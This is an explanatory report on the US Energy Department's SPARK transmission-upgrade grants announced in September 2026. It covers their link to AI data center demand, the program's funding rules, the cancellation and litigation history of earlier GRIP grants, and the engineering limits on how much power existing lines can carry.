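# The US Energy Department's September 2026 grid upgrade funding (SPARK) and power for AI data centers

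## What the Energy Department announced, and the grid terms needed to follow it

SPARK is a US Department of Energy (DOE) program that pays part of the cost of getting more capacity out of existing power lines. The name stands for Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology Upgrades. On September 24, 2026, DOE's Office of Electricity announced the 31 projects in 26 states that it had selected. Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented them the same day in Allentown, Pennsylvania, at a facility of PPL, the utility that serves much of the eastern part of the state. PPL joined Wright and local officials there to announce its own project to rewire a line in northern Pennsylvania (PPL Electric Utilities, 2026).

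*Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), describes $5.25 billion in grid upgrades, of which DOE would contribute $1.9 billion and the recipients $3.35 billion. DOE expects the recipients to reconductor or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of transmission line. Reconductoring means replacing a line's wires with ones that can carry more power, usually on the same towers. On nearly 21,000 additional miles, the recipients would install grid-enhancing technologies, which are sensors, software and devices that let lines carry more power without new wires. DOE estimates that the upgrades would together add more than 23 gigawatts of capacity to the grid, meaning room to carry power rather than new power plants. It also expects better reliability and lower electricity costs for about 100 million Americans.

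### Why some reports have $2 billion and others $5.25 billion

Both sums are right, but they measure different things. The smaller, $1.9 billion, is what the federal government plans to pay. *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (Levy and Daly, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, rounded that figure up, as did the version in Fortune, *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power* (Levy and Daly, 2026). *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (Howland, 2026), a trade press story, kept the exact figure.

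The larger sum is the total cost of the projects. DOE would cover about 36% of it, and the recipients must pay the rest, which is called the cost share. Some headlines wrongly attribute the full amount to the federal government, including TechRadar's *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid* (Amir, 2026) and *US DoE plans to invest $5.25bn in 31 electricity grid upgrades* (Mishra, 2026). The line beneath the TechRadar headline does give the federal part as nearly $2 billion. The split matters to anyone who pays an electricity bill, because a regulated utility normally recovers its own spending from its customers.

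The cost share is $3.35 billion. Enerdata's *US DOE announces USD5.25bn funding for grid projects* (2026) gives it as $2.35 billion, evidently a misprint, because the two parts then add up to less than the total in the same sentence.

### A selection, not yet a signed award

DOE announced only an "intention to help fund" the projects. It expects to make the awards between October 2026 and January 2027, according to its SPARK page. Until then, DOE and the selected applicants still have terms to settle. In October, *US DoE selects Three Corners Connector for SPARK programme* (Pattanaik, 2026) described one of the chosen projects as selected to enter negotiations for potential funding. That is more accurate than the AP's "will spend", or than PPL's statement to the AP that it "is receiving" $71.5 million. As of early December 2026, about eight weeks of the award period remain.

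At the Allentown news conference, Wright said work should begin right away and that he hoped some of the gains would arrive before this winter, when extreme weather can raise both demand and prices. That timing looks very tight for new wires if DOE signs some awards only in January. Sensors and software are more likely to be ready by then, since a utility can install them much faster than it can restring a line.

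Levy and Daly report that Wright did not know whether the projects would have gone ahead without federal money. Many had been under consideration before DOE offered the grants, but the recipients had not "quite pulled the trigger". The 23 gigawatts are therefore what DOE expects the projects to add. The grants themselves add some smaller amount, or the same amount sooner, and nobody has estimated how much or how much sooner.

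### AI in the coverage and in DOE's own account

The press tied the program closely to AI. *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (Daly and Levy, 2026), an early version of the AP story, opened with the administration's efforts to avoid blackouts as AI drives up demand. It then covered data centers that come online faster than new power plants, bills that rise faster than inflation in many parts of the country, and the local opposition that had made data centers an issue in the midterm elections. Amir wrote in the headline that the money was "to help power new AI data centers". The setting fit this reading, since PPL told the AP that two data centers in its territory had started up in 2026 and six more were under construction. Including those in advanced planning, the company thought its peak demand could quintuple by 2032. But DOE's own release led with reliability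 and cost. Both are in its title, and Wright promises "affordable, reliable, and secure power" from infrastructure the country already has.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because DOE has made the connection to AI elsewhere. SPARK is part of Speed to Power, a wider effort to speed up large transmission and generation projects. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Speed to Power Initiative, Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects* (2025) gives the initiative's first purpose as having enough power to win the global AI race. DOE also lists SPARK on *Powering America’s AI Future*, its web page for data center developers. One of SPARK's three funding categories favors transmission that helps "new large loads", meaning single customers with very high demand, and data centers are the obvious example. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department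 Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (2026), a March 12 release publicizing the competition about two weeks after it opened, put rising electricity demand ahead of lower costs.

A former DOE official quoted in Latitude Media's *Does new SPARK grid funding mean that the dust is settling* thought the purpose of the grants had changed. Two earlier rounds from the same pool of money, under the Biden administration, had focused on extreme weather, renewable energy and equipment near the customer, while this round appeared to be about data center growth. DOE's own documents mostly support the official's interpretation. The new capacity is not necessarily for data centers alone, though, because an upgraded line serves any customer who draws power from it.

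### Power, energy and the parts of the grid

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which energy flows. Energy is the total amount that flows over a period of time. A 2-kilowatt kettle draws that much power whenever it is on, and in three minutes it uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 0.1 gigawatts, uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Households pay mostly for energy, measured in kilowatt-hours. Engineers who plan the grid worry more about power, because production and consumption have to match from second to second and batteries can cover only part of any gap. The hour of highest demand matters most to them, which is why PPL's forecast was about its peak.

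Electricity passes through three stages on its way to a customer:

- **Generation** is the making of electricity, in power plants that burn gas or coal, split uranium, or use water, wind or sunlight.
- **Transmission** is the bulk movement of power at high voltage, in the United States mostly between about 69,000 and 765,000 volts, over tall lines and through the substations that join them.
- **Distribution** is local delivery at much lower voltage, along the streets to homes and shops.

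Transmission lines run at high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat. The power a line delivers is roughly voltage times current, while the heat loss grows with the square of the current. If the voltage is ten times higher, a tenth of the current delivers the same power, and the loss in the same wire falls to a hundredth. Transformers at substations step the voltage up near the power plant and down again near the customers. Houses receive power at 120 and 240 volts. Data centers of at least 100 megawatts often skip the distribution stage and connect to the transmission system through their own substations.

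SPARK mainly concerns the transmission stage. It can let a power plant's output reach more or different customers, but transmission lines don't generate electricity.

### Who owns the lines and who runs them

The American grid has many owners. Shareholder-owned companies such as PPL own most of the transmission lines. Others belong to customer-owned cooperatives, city utilities, states, federal agencies and companies that only do transmission. DOE owns some lines through agencies such as the Bonneville Power Administration in the Northwest, but in most of the country it has to persuade other owners to invest, and grants are one way to do that. According to the AP, the SPARK recipients include utilities, cooperatives and four state agencies.

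Operating transmission lines is a separate job from owning them. For roughly two-thirds of US electricity demand, a regional grid operator does this job. It owns no lines but decides, minute by minute, which plants run and how much power the lines may carry between them. The largest of the seven regional operators, PJM, covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, including PPL's territory. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, the utility that owns the lines also operates them. DOE's list of eligible applicants reflects these divisions, listing grid operators, transmission owners, distribution providers and generators separately. An upgrade may therefore need the consent of more than one organization. If PPL installs wire that can carry more power, customers see no benefit until PJM uses the higher limit in its calculations.

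Ownership also affects which upgrades get built. In the early AP story, Daly and Levy reported that critics say utilities avoid cheap efficiency measures because they earn more by building large, expensive projects. Julia Selker, head of the WATT Coalition, a trade association for grid-enhancing technologies, told the AP that American utilities lag behind places like Europe in adopting them, despite earlier federal spending on development and testing. Drew Maloney, chief executive of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents for-profit utilities, answered that its members make a "significant investment" in new technology every year. Both speak for companies with money at stake. Their statements are compatible, since a utility can spend heavily on new technology and still pass over the cheapest kind.

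### Congestion

Most of these upgrades address congestion. Congestion occurs when a limit on the lines keeps cheaper power from reaching customers, so the operator has to run more expensive plants instead.

A simple example is a grid with two areas, West and East, connected by one line. West has a 1,000-megawatt plant that produces electricity for $20 a megawatt-hour. East has a plant of the same size that produces it for $60. Customers in West draw 200 megawatts and customers in East draw 700. The western plant could supply everyone for $18,000 an hour, but the line can carry only 400 megawatts, so the eastern plant has to produce the remaining 300. This raises the total production cost to $30,000 an hour.

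| Line limit | West plant makes | East plant makes | Production cost per hour | Cost of one more megawatt-hour in East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 600 MW | 300 MW | $30,000 | $60 |
| 500 MW | 700 MW | 200 MW | $26,000 | $60 |
| 800 MW | 900 MW | 0 MW | $18,000 | $20 |

An extra 100 megawatts on the line saves $4,000 an hour, which is 100 times the $40 gap between the plants. In regions with grid operators, the wholesale price at each place follows the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. At a limit of 500 megawatts, that extra megawatt-hour in East still comes from the more expensive plant, so the price in the last column stays at $60 even though the system has become cheaper to run. The price drops only when the line can carry all the power East would buy from the other side.

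Congestion can also cause a shortage. Suppose an 800-megawatt data center opens in East, raising demand there to 1,500 megawatts. The eastern plant at full output and the line at its old limit of 400 megawatts together supply only 1,400. East is 100 megawatts short, even though 400 megawatts of the western plant's capacity is idle. Raising the line's limit to 500 megawatts closes the gap without a new power plant. But the western plant has only 800 megawatts to send after serving its own area, so raising the limit above 800 would not bring East any more power.

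The limit in this example is a transfer capacity, the most power that a network can move between two areas without breaking any operating limit. On a real grid, it usually depends on more than one line. Power divides among all the paths between the two areas, with more flowing on paths with less electrical resistance, whether or not they have room. A single full line can therefore limit transfers for a whole region while the lines beside it run half empty. One solution is to put new wire on that line. Another, which the AP story also describes, is to install equipment that directs power from the full line onto the others.

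## How SPARK chooses and pays for projects

SPARK's money comes from the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. DOE combined three of the act's grid grants into the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP) program, which can award up to $10.5 billion over five years. The Biden administration ran the first two rounds, for fiscal years 2022–2023 and 2023–2024. DOE made more than 100 grants from those rounds, in October 2023, August 2024 and October 2024 (St. John, 2026, *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants that would fix the grid*).

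SPARK is the third round. The Department of Energy (DOE) set its rules in a funding notice, *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* (2026), and renamed the round to make clear its new emphasis on line capacity. Because the underlying law stayed the same, SPARK still has funding categories called Grid Resilience and Smart Grid, and some of its rules concern storms and small utilities.

Applications for SPARK were due on May 20, 2026, according to the funding notice, which is dated March 12. The official grants listing, the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* (2026), gives the same dates. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) web page for SPARK dates the notice to February 25 and the deadline to May 5, but applicants had to follow the notice. They also had to submit a short concept paper by April 2. DOE then told each applicant whether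 it encouraged or discouraged an application, but discouraged applicants could still apply.

### The three topic areas

DOE divided the money among three topic areas, each with its own section of the 2021 law behind it.

| Topic area | Budget | Expected awards | DOE money per award | Who may apply | Minimum cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience | $427 million | 5–10 | $10–100 million | Grid operators, transmission owners, distribution providers, generators, storage operators, fuel suppliers | 50% (25% for small utilities) |
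| Smart Grid | $614 million | 25–40 | $10–50 million | Companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments, tribes | 50% |
| Grid Innovation | $862 million | 3–8 | $100–250 million | States, groups of states, tribes, local governments, utility commissions | 50% |

DOE expected to make 33 to 58 awards but selected 31 projects. Federal funding averages about $61 million per project.

Utility companies cannot apply for Grid Innovation money, the largest of the three budgets, but they can receive it through an applicant as partners, called subrecipients. A state agency may therefore hold the grant for lines that private companies will build and own.

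Small utilities get easier terms under Grid Resilience. DOE counts a utility as small if it sells no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly what four or five 100-megawatt data centers would use running constantly. Small utilities must pay only a quarter of a project's cost. The law also reserves 30% of the Grid Resilience budget for them, about $128 million, and DOE expected to make three to six awards from that share.

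In the Grid Resilience topic area, an award also cannot exceed what the applicant spent over the previous three years on preventing outages or reducing their effects. A utility that spent $20 million on such work over those three years can get at most $20 million.

### The federal share

DOE may pay up to half of the total cost of most projects. Across all the selected projects, it plans to pay $1.9 billion, or about 36% of the total. Recipients offered the other $3.35 billion, about $1.76 for each federal dollar.

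The limits on award size probably explain part of the difference. A $200 million Smart Grid project can expect about $50 million from DOE, or only a quarter of its cost. DOE also told applicants that it might consider whether their cost share made the best use of its funds, which gave them a reason to offer more than the minimum.

A low federal share spreads the money over more projects. But it makes it harder to tell how much the grants accomplish, because a company willing to pay nearly two-thirds of the cost might have paid all of it without a grant.

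Under DOE's rules, recipients cannot pay their share of project costs with other federal grants, DOE loans, or income they hope to earn from the project after the grant period ends. They can use loans from private lenders.

### How DOE scored the applications

Technical approach and impact made up 40% of an application's score. Financial and market viability, management, and the work plan made up 20% each. Under each heading, DOE listed several items and gave them equal weight, which makes it possible to work out roughly what each was worth:

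- **Speed** appears in two of the nine technical items, one on near-term impact and one on reaching technical objectives quickly. Together they are worth about 9 points out of 100.
- **Lower costs for customers** is one technical item, worth about 4 points.
- **Need for the grant**, meaning how far the project depends on DOE's money, is one of eight financial items. It is worth 2.5 points.

An applicant could therefore score very well with a project it would have built anyway, and Wright did not rule this out in September.

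Applicants in all three areas had to show a measurable gain in transfer capacity, the amount of power a path can carry. They had to state the capacity before and after the project, in megawatts and as a percentage, and support both figures with engineering models or performance data. DOE's benchmark was a gain of at least 50% for physical upgrades such as new wire, and at least 25% for software and other operational changes. DOE listed these benchmarks among several benefits a project could offer, so they were not strict requirements for every application. But it repeated the 50% figure in its descriptions of line upgrades under both Grid Resilience and Grid Innovation.

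DOE also wanted projects to use existing rights of way, the strips of land where utilities already have permission to run lines. This fits the emphasis on speed, because getting land and permits for a new route can take years.

Serving large loads counted in an applicant's favor but wasn't required. Each applicant had to document at least one of three benefits: supporting growing demand and lowering the cost of connecting large customers, reducing congestion and consumer costs, or improving reliability. Grid Innovation focuses most on large customers, giving priority to methods that others could copy to connect new large loads. Smart Grid money can pay for controls that let a large customer's backup generators support the grid. The notice gives data centers and factories as examples of the growing demand that projects might serve.

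Besides the scores, the DOE official who selected projects could consider geographic spread, the use of American-made materials, and whether a project advanced the administration's policy priorities. Federal grant programs commonly allow this kind of discretion, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know why one project was chosen over another.

### What DOE would not fund

DOE excluded projects that include wind or solar generation, because operators cannot increase its output on demand. It also excluded projects that give priority to connecting wind or solar plants. This was a clear change from the earlier rounds, although an upgraded line will carry power from any plant connected to the network.

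Other exclusions follow from the law or from the new focus on capacity:

- Grid Resilience money cannot pay for new power plants, cybersecurity or most large batteries.
- Smart Grid money cannot pay for new wires alone. The wires have to support sensors or digital controls.
- Grid Innovation money cannot go to projects that consist mainly of studies.
- No topic area supports large customer rebate programs or technology at an early stage of development. For conductors and grid-enhancing technologies, someone must at least have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions.

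### From selection to payment

After selecting a project, the Department of Energy (DOE) negotiates the scope, budget, milestones and cost share with the applicant. In its slides, *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology*, DOE warned applicants to expect "fast-paced negotiations". Smart Grid and Grid Innovation applicants must also submit a cybersecurity plan before they can receive money.

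The projects also need an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they fund, and DOE had each applicant fill in an environmental questionnaire. Review times will vary because new wires on existing towers usually raise fewer issues than a line on a new route.

DOE and the recipient then sign a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. DOE shares responsibility for managing the project and can change its technical direction. At set points, it holds a "go/no-go" review to decide whether to continue the funding, redirect the work, withhold money or end its support. DOE gives three possible reasons for ending support, which are insufficient progress, lack of funding, and a "change in strategic direction", and the last could apply even to a recipient that meets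 every milestone.

DOE pays in stages, mostly by reimbursement. A recipient spends money, submits its costs and receives the federal share. If DOE has agreed to pay 36% and the recipient spends $10 million, it can claim $3.6 million. The recipient normally has to contribute its own share as the work proceeds. This protects taxpayers if a project fails early, but it also means a recipient may have spent a lot of money that DOE has not yet reimbursed.

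Projects can last up to 48 months, so those that use the full period would finish between October 2030 and January 2031.

In early December 2026, DOE's SPARK page still described the awards as expected and listed no signed agreements, though DOE and a recipient could have signed one without announcing it.

### What happened to the earlier GRIP awards

The history of GRIP suggests that being selected does not guarantee funding. In May 2025 the Trump administration began a case-by-case review of DOE's existing awards, including many with signed agreements. *Continued uncertainty* (2026), by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, reports that DOE canceled 24 awards that month. In October DOE announced a list of 321 terminations, worth about $7.56 billion, that included those 24.

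The October list had 26 grants from the Grid Deployment Office, which then ran GRIP, according to Canary Media's *Trump admin targets blue-state grants meant to ease US electricity woes*. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* counts three GRIP awards, in California, Minnesota and Oregon, among the largest that DOE canceled. St. John contacted some of the GRIP recipients and checked federal payment records. By August 2026 their grants had gone in very different directions:

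| Recipient or project | Grant | Paid by DOE | Status by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California transmission upgrade | $630.6 million | Nothing | Terminated |
| Midwest transmission lines, through the Minnesota Department of Commerce | $464 million | Nothing | DOE has agreed to honor it, according to the state |
| Sacramento Municipal Utility District | $50 million | Almost $33 million | Terminated, but the utility is continuing the work |
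| Portland General Electric, computing devices for the local grid | $50 million | $1.2 million | Terminated, but DOE may reinstate it |
| Alliant Energy, Wisconsin | $50 million | Nothing | Terminated, and the utility then withdrew |

The California grant is the closest parallel to SPARK. A group that included the state's energy commission and the utility Southern California Edison planned to upgrade more than 100 miles of high-voltage line along existing routes with advanced conductors. Five months after terminating that grant, DOE opened a competition for the same kind of work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s $7.6 Billion Energy Cuts Hit California Grid Upgrade* (2025) describes the California project as meant to give faster access to clean energy, an aim that SPARK's rules do not favor.

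Reimbursement is risky for utilities because they spend their own money first, as Sacramento's experience shows. Its utility had spent nearly $100 million of its own money on smart meters and other equipment. DOE canceled the grant on October 10, 2025, and has not reimbursed any costs from after that date. Alliant had received nothing and is now pursuing many of the same goals under a 10-year plan with no set timeline.

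The Midwest grant has a different problem, which comes from who holds it. The lines would join two regional grids and help connect nearly 30 gigawatts of new power plants in seven states. Six of those states voted for Trump in 2024, but the agency that holds the grant is in the seventh, Minnesota. Applicants for SPARK's Grid Innovation money must also be state or local bodies, so those projects could face the same problem under a future administration.

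In April 2026 DOE reportedly sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards that it planned to "retain/modify". CATF found that 86 of them, worth about $3.4 billion, came from the Grid Deployment Office, and that 13 of those 86 had been on the October termination list. The office also ran other programs, so not all 86 are GRIP awards. The list did not show which awards DOE would change or how, and CATF warned that being listed did not guarantee funding.

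Many other recipients still have their grants but have not received their money. A former DOE official told St. John the department was "stalling, stonewalling, and ghosting" them. Emlyn Bottomley, a consultant and former Biden administration official, estimated that $9.1 billion of about $11.4 billion in DOE grid funding was at risk because of stalled payments or shortened timelines. The estimate is rough, since Bottomley counted only $400 million as canceled outright. That is less than the California grant alone, so the tracking must classify some terminations differently.

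### DOE's reasons and the critics' case

When DOE announced the October terminations, it said the projects did not do enough for the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not give taxpayers a positive return. A spokesperson later told St. John that the GRIP review had considered whether projects met their milestones, remained feasible and still served the department's priorities. Those are ordinary reasons to end a grant, and any new administration can reasonably review the grants it inherits.

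Critics, including Democrats in Congress, said DOE was punishing states that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and they objected to the loss of useful projects. E&E News' *DOE’s $8B kill list hits major grid projects* notes that stronger links between the two Midwestern grids would have let more power flow during two severe winter storms. Minnesota officials warned in the Star Tribune's *Energy grants canceled by Trump administration could push up power bills* that customers would probably pay for the lines instead.

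A court filing that became public in July 2026 largely confirmed the charge that the grant cancellations were political. In the case, which involved the University of California, DOE agreed to a set of facts to avoid having to hand over evidence. According to FactCheck.org's *Wright’s Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States* (2026), DOE admitted that it had reviewed about 2,300 grants, marked 624 for termination and sent the list to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which picked out the grants for the October notices. DOE then terminated 284. One was in Canada, and the rest were in states that had voted for Harris and had two senators in the Democratic caucus. The other 340 grants marked for termination were in states that had voted for Trump and had at least one Republican senator, and DOE had terminated none of them as of mid-May 2026.

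DOE agreed in the filing that the choice of grants for the October notices was "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". It still maintains that politics played no part in the original reviews. Wright called the cancellation announcements "a timing question" and said his department had not chosen which cancellations to announce.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the reviews may have judged all 624 grants on their merits. But that does not explain why only some recipients lost their money. The timing defense has also weakened over the months. When FactCheck.org asked whether DOE had canceled any of the grants in Republican states, the department did not answer directly.

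### What the courts have done

Recipients of terminated grants can appeal within DOE, try to renegotiate, or sue. Six plaintiffs, including the city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, sued in November 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*. They argued that DOE had violated their rights to free speech and equal protection.

In January 2026 the federal district court in Washington ruled that the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The government usually has to show only that the distinction it draws is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. The court found no such connection, Smart Cities Dive reported. The ruling covered seven grants worth $27.6 million.

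In June, Judge Amit Mehta of the same court overturned 11 more cancellations, worth $82.1 million (DiGangi 2026, *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*). By then, the government had agreed that location was the primary reason for the cancellations (Farah and Marshall 2026, *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states*). Together, the two rulings cover about 1.5% of the money in the October announcement. More suits are pending, and the July filing should help the plaintiffs, since DOE has now admitted that location was the only reason.

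An appeals court reached a partly different result in August 2026, in a case about a broader freeze by several agencies on thousands of grants from Biden-era laws. The court blocked the freeze but said that agencies cannot be forced to pay out the grants (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Part of the dispute is over whether terminating a grant is a breach of contract. If it is, a recipient may have to seek damages in a separate court that usually cannot order an agency to restart the grant. By the time the recipient wins, it may have abandoned the project or paid for it another way.

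Congress also directed DOE, in instructions accompanying the department's 2026 budget, to follow its published procedures before ending an award for no longer serving agency priorities. The instructions make such terminations slower and easier to challenge but do not prohibit them.

### How secure the SPARK selections are

The selected applicants have less protection today than Sacramento had in October 2025, when it had an award to defend and had already collected most of its grant. SPARK applicants without a signed agreement have neither, and DOE could fail to reach terms with them. For now this seems unlikely in most cases, because the same administration wrote the rules, chose the projects and has publicized them.

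The risk grows in January 2029, when a new president takes office and projects that use the full 48 months still have about two years to run. The new administration could decide that a program that excluded wind and solar no longer fits its priorities, and it could use the go/no-go reviews to act on that. Fast projects are much less exposed. A utility that installs sensors and software in 2027 could collect its whole grant before the 2028 election, while one that spends four years replacing wires would still be billing DOE then.

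## What limits the power an existing line can carry

New wires and sensors let a line carry more power only if they raise the limit it reaches first. On shorter lines that limit is usually heat, while longer lines tend to reach voltage or stability limits first. *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (Jones, Dvorkin and Craig, 2026), a modeling study of the western US grid, puts the boundary at about 100 kilometers (62 miles) and notes that most of the region's high-voltage lines are shorter than that. Substation equipment can limit a line of any length, as can the need to keep the grid running if part of it fails.

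### Heat, sag and loss of strength

Current heats a wire because the metal resists it. The hot wire gets longer, and since the towers hold its ends in place, it sags lower in the middle. A small increase in length causes a much larger increase in sag. A wire that hangs 30 feet below its supports at the middle of a 900-foot span is only about 32 inches longer than the span. Another six inches of wire would lower the middle by more than two and a half feet.

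A wire that hangs too low can send current into a tree, a vehicle or a person. The National Electrical Safety Code sets minimum clearances above the ground and other objects, and many line owners add a margin. PJM's *Guide for Determination of Bare Overhead Transmission Conductors* (2022), which the grid operator's member utilities use to rate their lines, cites a recommended margin of 3 feet.

Heat can also weaken a wire permanently. The standard wire in the United States has strands of hardened aluminum around a steel core. According to PJM, the aluminum starts to soften at about 93°C, although the effect is negligible below 100°C and depends on how long the heat lasts. The steel does not soften at these temperatures, and in "Drake", a common size, it provides 56% of the wire's strength. PJM's engineers estimated in 1973 that a Drake line with a maximum design temperature of 130°C would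 lose no strength over 35 years of typical use, and that one designed for 180°C would lose 8%.

The line's owner sets a maximum temperature for the wire based on clearance, strength and the heat tolerance of the metal fittings. For standard wire, this limit is often 100°C or a little less.

### The heat balance

A wire with a steady current settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as it gains it. Most US utilities calculate this with Standard 738 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Singh, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738*, use the current version of its equation, which in simplified notation is:

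**I²R + Qsun = Qwind + Qrad**

Heating is on the left and cooling on the right, all in watts per meter of wire. I is the current in amperes, and R is the wire's resistance in ohms per meter, so I²R is the heat that the current produces. Qsun is the heat from sunlight, Qwind the heat that moving air carries away, and Qrad the heat that the wire radiates to its surroundings. To find the highest safe current, an engineer sets the wire at its maximum temperature and solves for I:

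**I = √[(Qwind + Qrad − Qsun) ÷ R]**

Drake, the standard's example wire, is a little over an inch thick and has a resistance of about 0.0000939 ohms per meter at 100°C. *Sensitivity Effects of High Temperature Overhead Conductors to Line Rating Variables* (Abboud, Gentle and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the other three terms and a typical set of cautious weather conditions: air at 40°C (104°F), full sun, and a wind of 0.61 meters per second (1.4 miles per hour) straight across the wire.

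| Term | Formula | Result for Drake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwind | F × (1.01 + 1.35 × N^0.52) × k × (Tw − Ta) | 82.1 watts per meter |
| Qrad | 17.8 × D × ε × [(Tw ÷ 100)⁴ − (Ta ÷ 100)⁴] | 39.2 watts per meter |
| Qsun | α × S × D | 22.5 watts per meter |

The symbols and their values here are:

- **Tw and Ta**, the temperatures of the wire and the air in kelvins: 373 and 313.
- **D**, the diameter of the wire: 0.02814 meters.
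- **ε**, the emissivity, or how readily the surface radiates heat on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.8.
- **α**, the absorptivity, or the share of sunlight that the surface absorbs: 0.8.
- **S**, the strength of the sunlight: 1,000 watts per square meter.
- **F**, a factor for wind direction: 1 for wind straight across the wire, and less for wind at an angle.
- **k**, the thermal conductivity of the air near the wire: 0.0295 watts per meter per kelvin.
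- **N**, the Reynolds number, which describes the airflow. It equals the diameter times the wind speed times the air's density, divided by the air's viscosity: about 865.

The standard also has a second wind formula, better suited to faster winds, and requires using the higher of the two results. Here the second formula gives 77, so the first formula's result of 82.1 is used.

At 100°C, the wire loses 98.8 watts per meter more than the sun adds, so the current can generate that much heat without pushing the wire past that temperature. Dividing 98.8 by the wire's resistance per meter and taking the square root gives a limit of about 1,025 amperes.

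A transmission circuit has three such wires, or sets of wires, and its power is √3 times the voltage times the current. At 230,000 volts, 1,025 amperes comes to about 408 megawatts, enough for four 100-megawatt data centers, if voltage and current rise and fall exactly together. In practice they are slightly out of step, so part of the current delivers no useful power. Engineers therefore often state line limits in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which equal megawatts only when voltage and current are exactly in step.

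The heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the net cooling raises the current limit by only 41%. Running at the limit also wastes power, because at 1,025 amperes the three wires turn about 480 kilowatts into heat on every mile of line.

### Static ratings and the capacity they leave unused

A line rating is the most current or power a line may carry under stated conditions. A static rating assumes the same weather all the time, or for a whole season. The wire has to be safe on a hot, still, sunny day, so the owner assumes weather close to that.

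The owner decides how cautious to be. The IEEE standard (2023) does not recommend any weather conditions or wire properties. Abboud and colleagues collected the assumptions of several US grid operators and utilities and applied each set to Drake. One California utility's assumptions gave 756 amperes, while those of a utility in the central United States gave 1,246. The California utility let the wire reach only 80°C and assumed a third as much wind as the other utility. At 230 kilovolts, the same wire could carry about 300 megawatts under the California assumptions and about 500 under the other utility's.

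Wind matters most. The IEEE formulas give these limits for Drake at 100°C in full sun:

| Air temperature | Wind across the wire | Highest current | Power at 230 kilovolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C (104°F) | None | 790 amperes | 315 MW |
| 40°C (104°F) | 0.61 m/s (1.4 mph) | 1,025 amperes | 408 MW |
| 20°C (68°F) | 0.61 m/s (1.4 mph) | 1,200 amperes | 478 MW |
| 40°C (104°F) | 3 m/s (6.7 mph) | 1,520 amperes | 606 MW |

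Cooling the air by 20°C adds 17% to the static limit. A light breeze on a hot day adds 48%.

The assumed conditions rarely occur together. Brown, Obika and colleagues (2024), in *Hourly dynamic line ratings for existing transmission across the contiguous United States*, checked seven years of weather at one location. Air of at least 40°C, full sun and wind of no more than 0.61 meters per second coincided in one hour out of 61,368. PJM is more cautious about wind and assumes none in its normal summer ratings. In its weather records, from Pittsburgh and Washington in the 1940s to 1960s, the air was still in about 0.5% of summer daytime hours and the wind was above 5 knots (about 6 miles per hour) in 80%. PJM acknowledges that these records are old and cover too few places.

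Jones and colleagues modeled line ratings for the middle of the century, when hotter air will lower static ratings. In their model, a rating based on each hour's actual weather would still exceed the static rating more than 99% of the time on the average line.

Static ratings can still be reasonable. At Brown and colleagues' location, the wind was at or below the assumed speed in 7.4% of hours, and in those hours the safety margin often came from cool air or cloud. A line can also cross many miles of varied terrain, and its most sheltered stretch limits the whole line. The unused capacity isn't always available when customers need it, because hot weather raises demand and, as Jones and colleagues note, tends to coincide with low wind.

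An owner can recover some of this capacity by adjusting the line's rating to the weather, or can install wire that tolerates more heat. Both raise the thermal limit, but other limits may then restrict how much power the line can carry.

### Voltage and stability on long lines

Alternating current creates a changing magnetic field around the wires, and this field opposes changes in the current. This effect, called reactance and measured in ohms, grows with the length of the line. Under heavy load, it lowers the voltage at the receiving end. If the voltage falls too far, customers' equipment can malfunction and the low voltage can spread to other parts of the grid.

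Reactance also limits how much power two ends of a line can exchange while staying in step. The voltage at the receiving end rises and falls slightly later than at the sending end. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Ignoring losses, the power on the line is:

**P = V₁ × V₂ × sin δ ÷ X**

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the angle between them, and X is the reactance of the whole line. Power increases with the angle up to 90 degrees, where *A Direct Power Controlled and Series Compensated EHV Transmission Line* (2013) gives the theoretical maximum as V₁ × V₂ ÷ X. Beyond 90 degrees, a larger angle delivers less power, and generators at the two ends can fall out of step.

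Planners stay well below the maximum so that the grid can ride out a large disturbance. *A general method for estimating zonal transmission interface limits from nodal network* (2023) describes angles of 35 to 45 degrees as typical limits, and limits the voltage drop along the line to 5%. At 45 degrees, a line carries 71% of its theoretical maximum.

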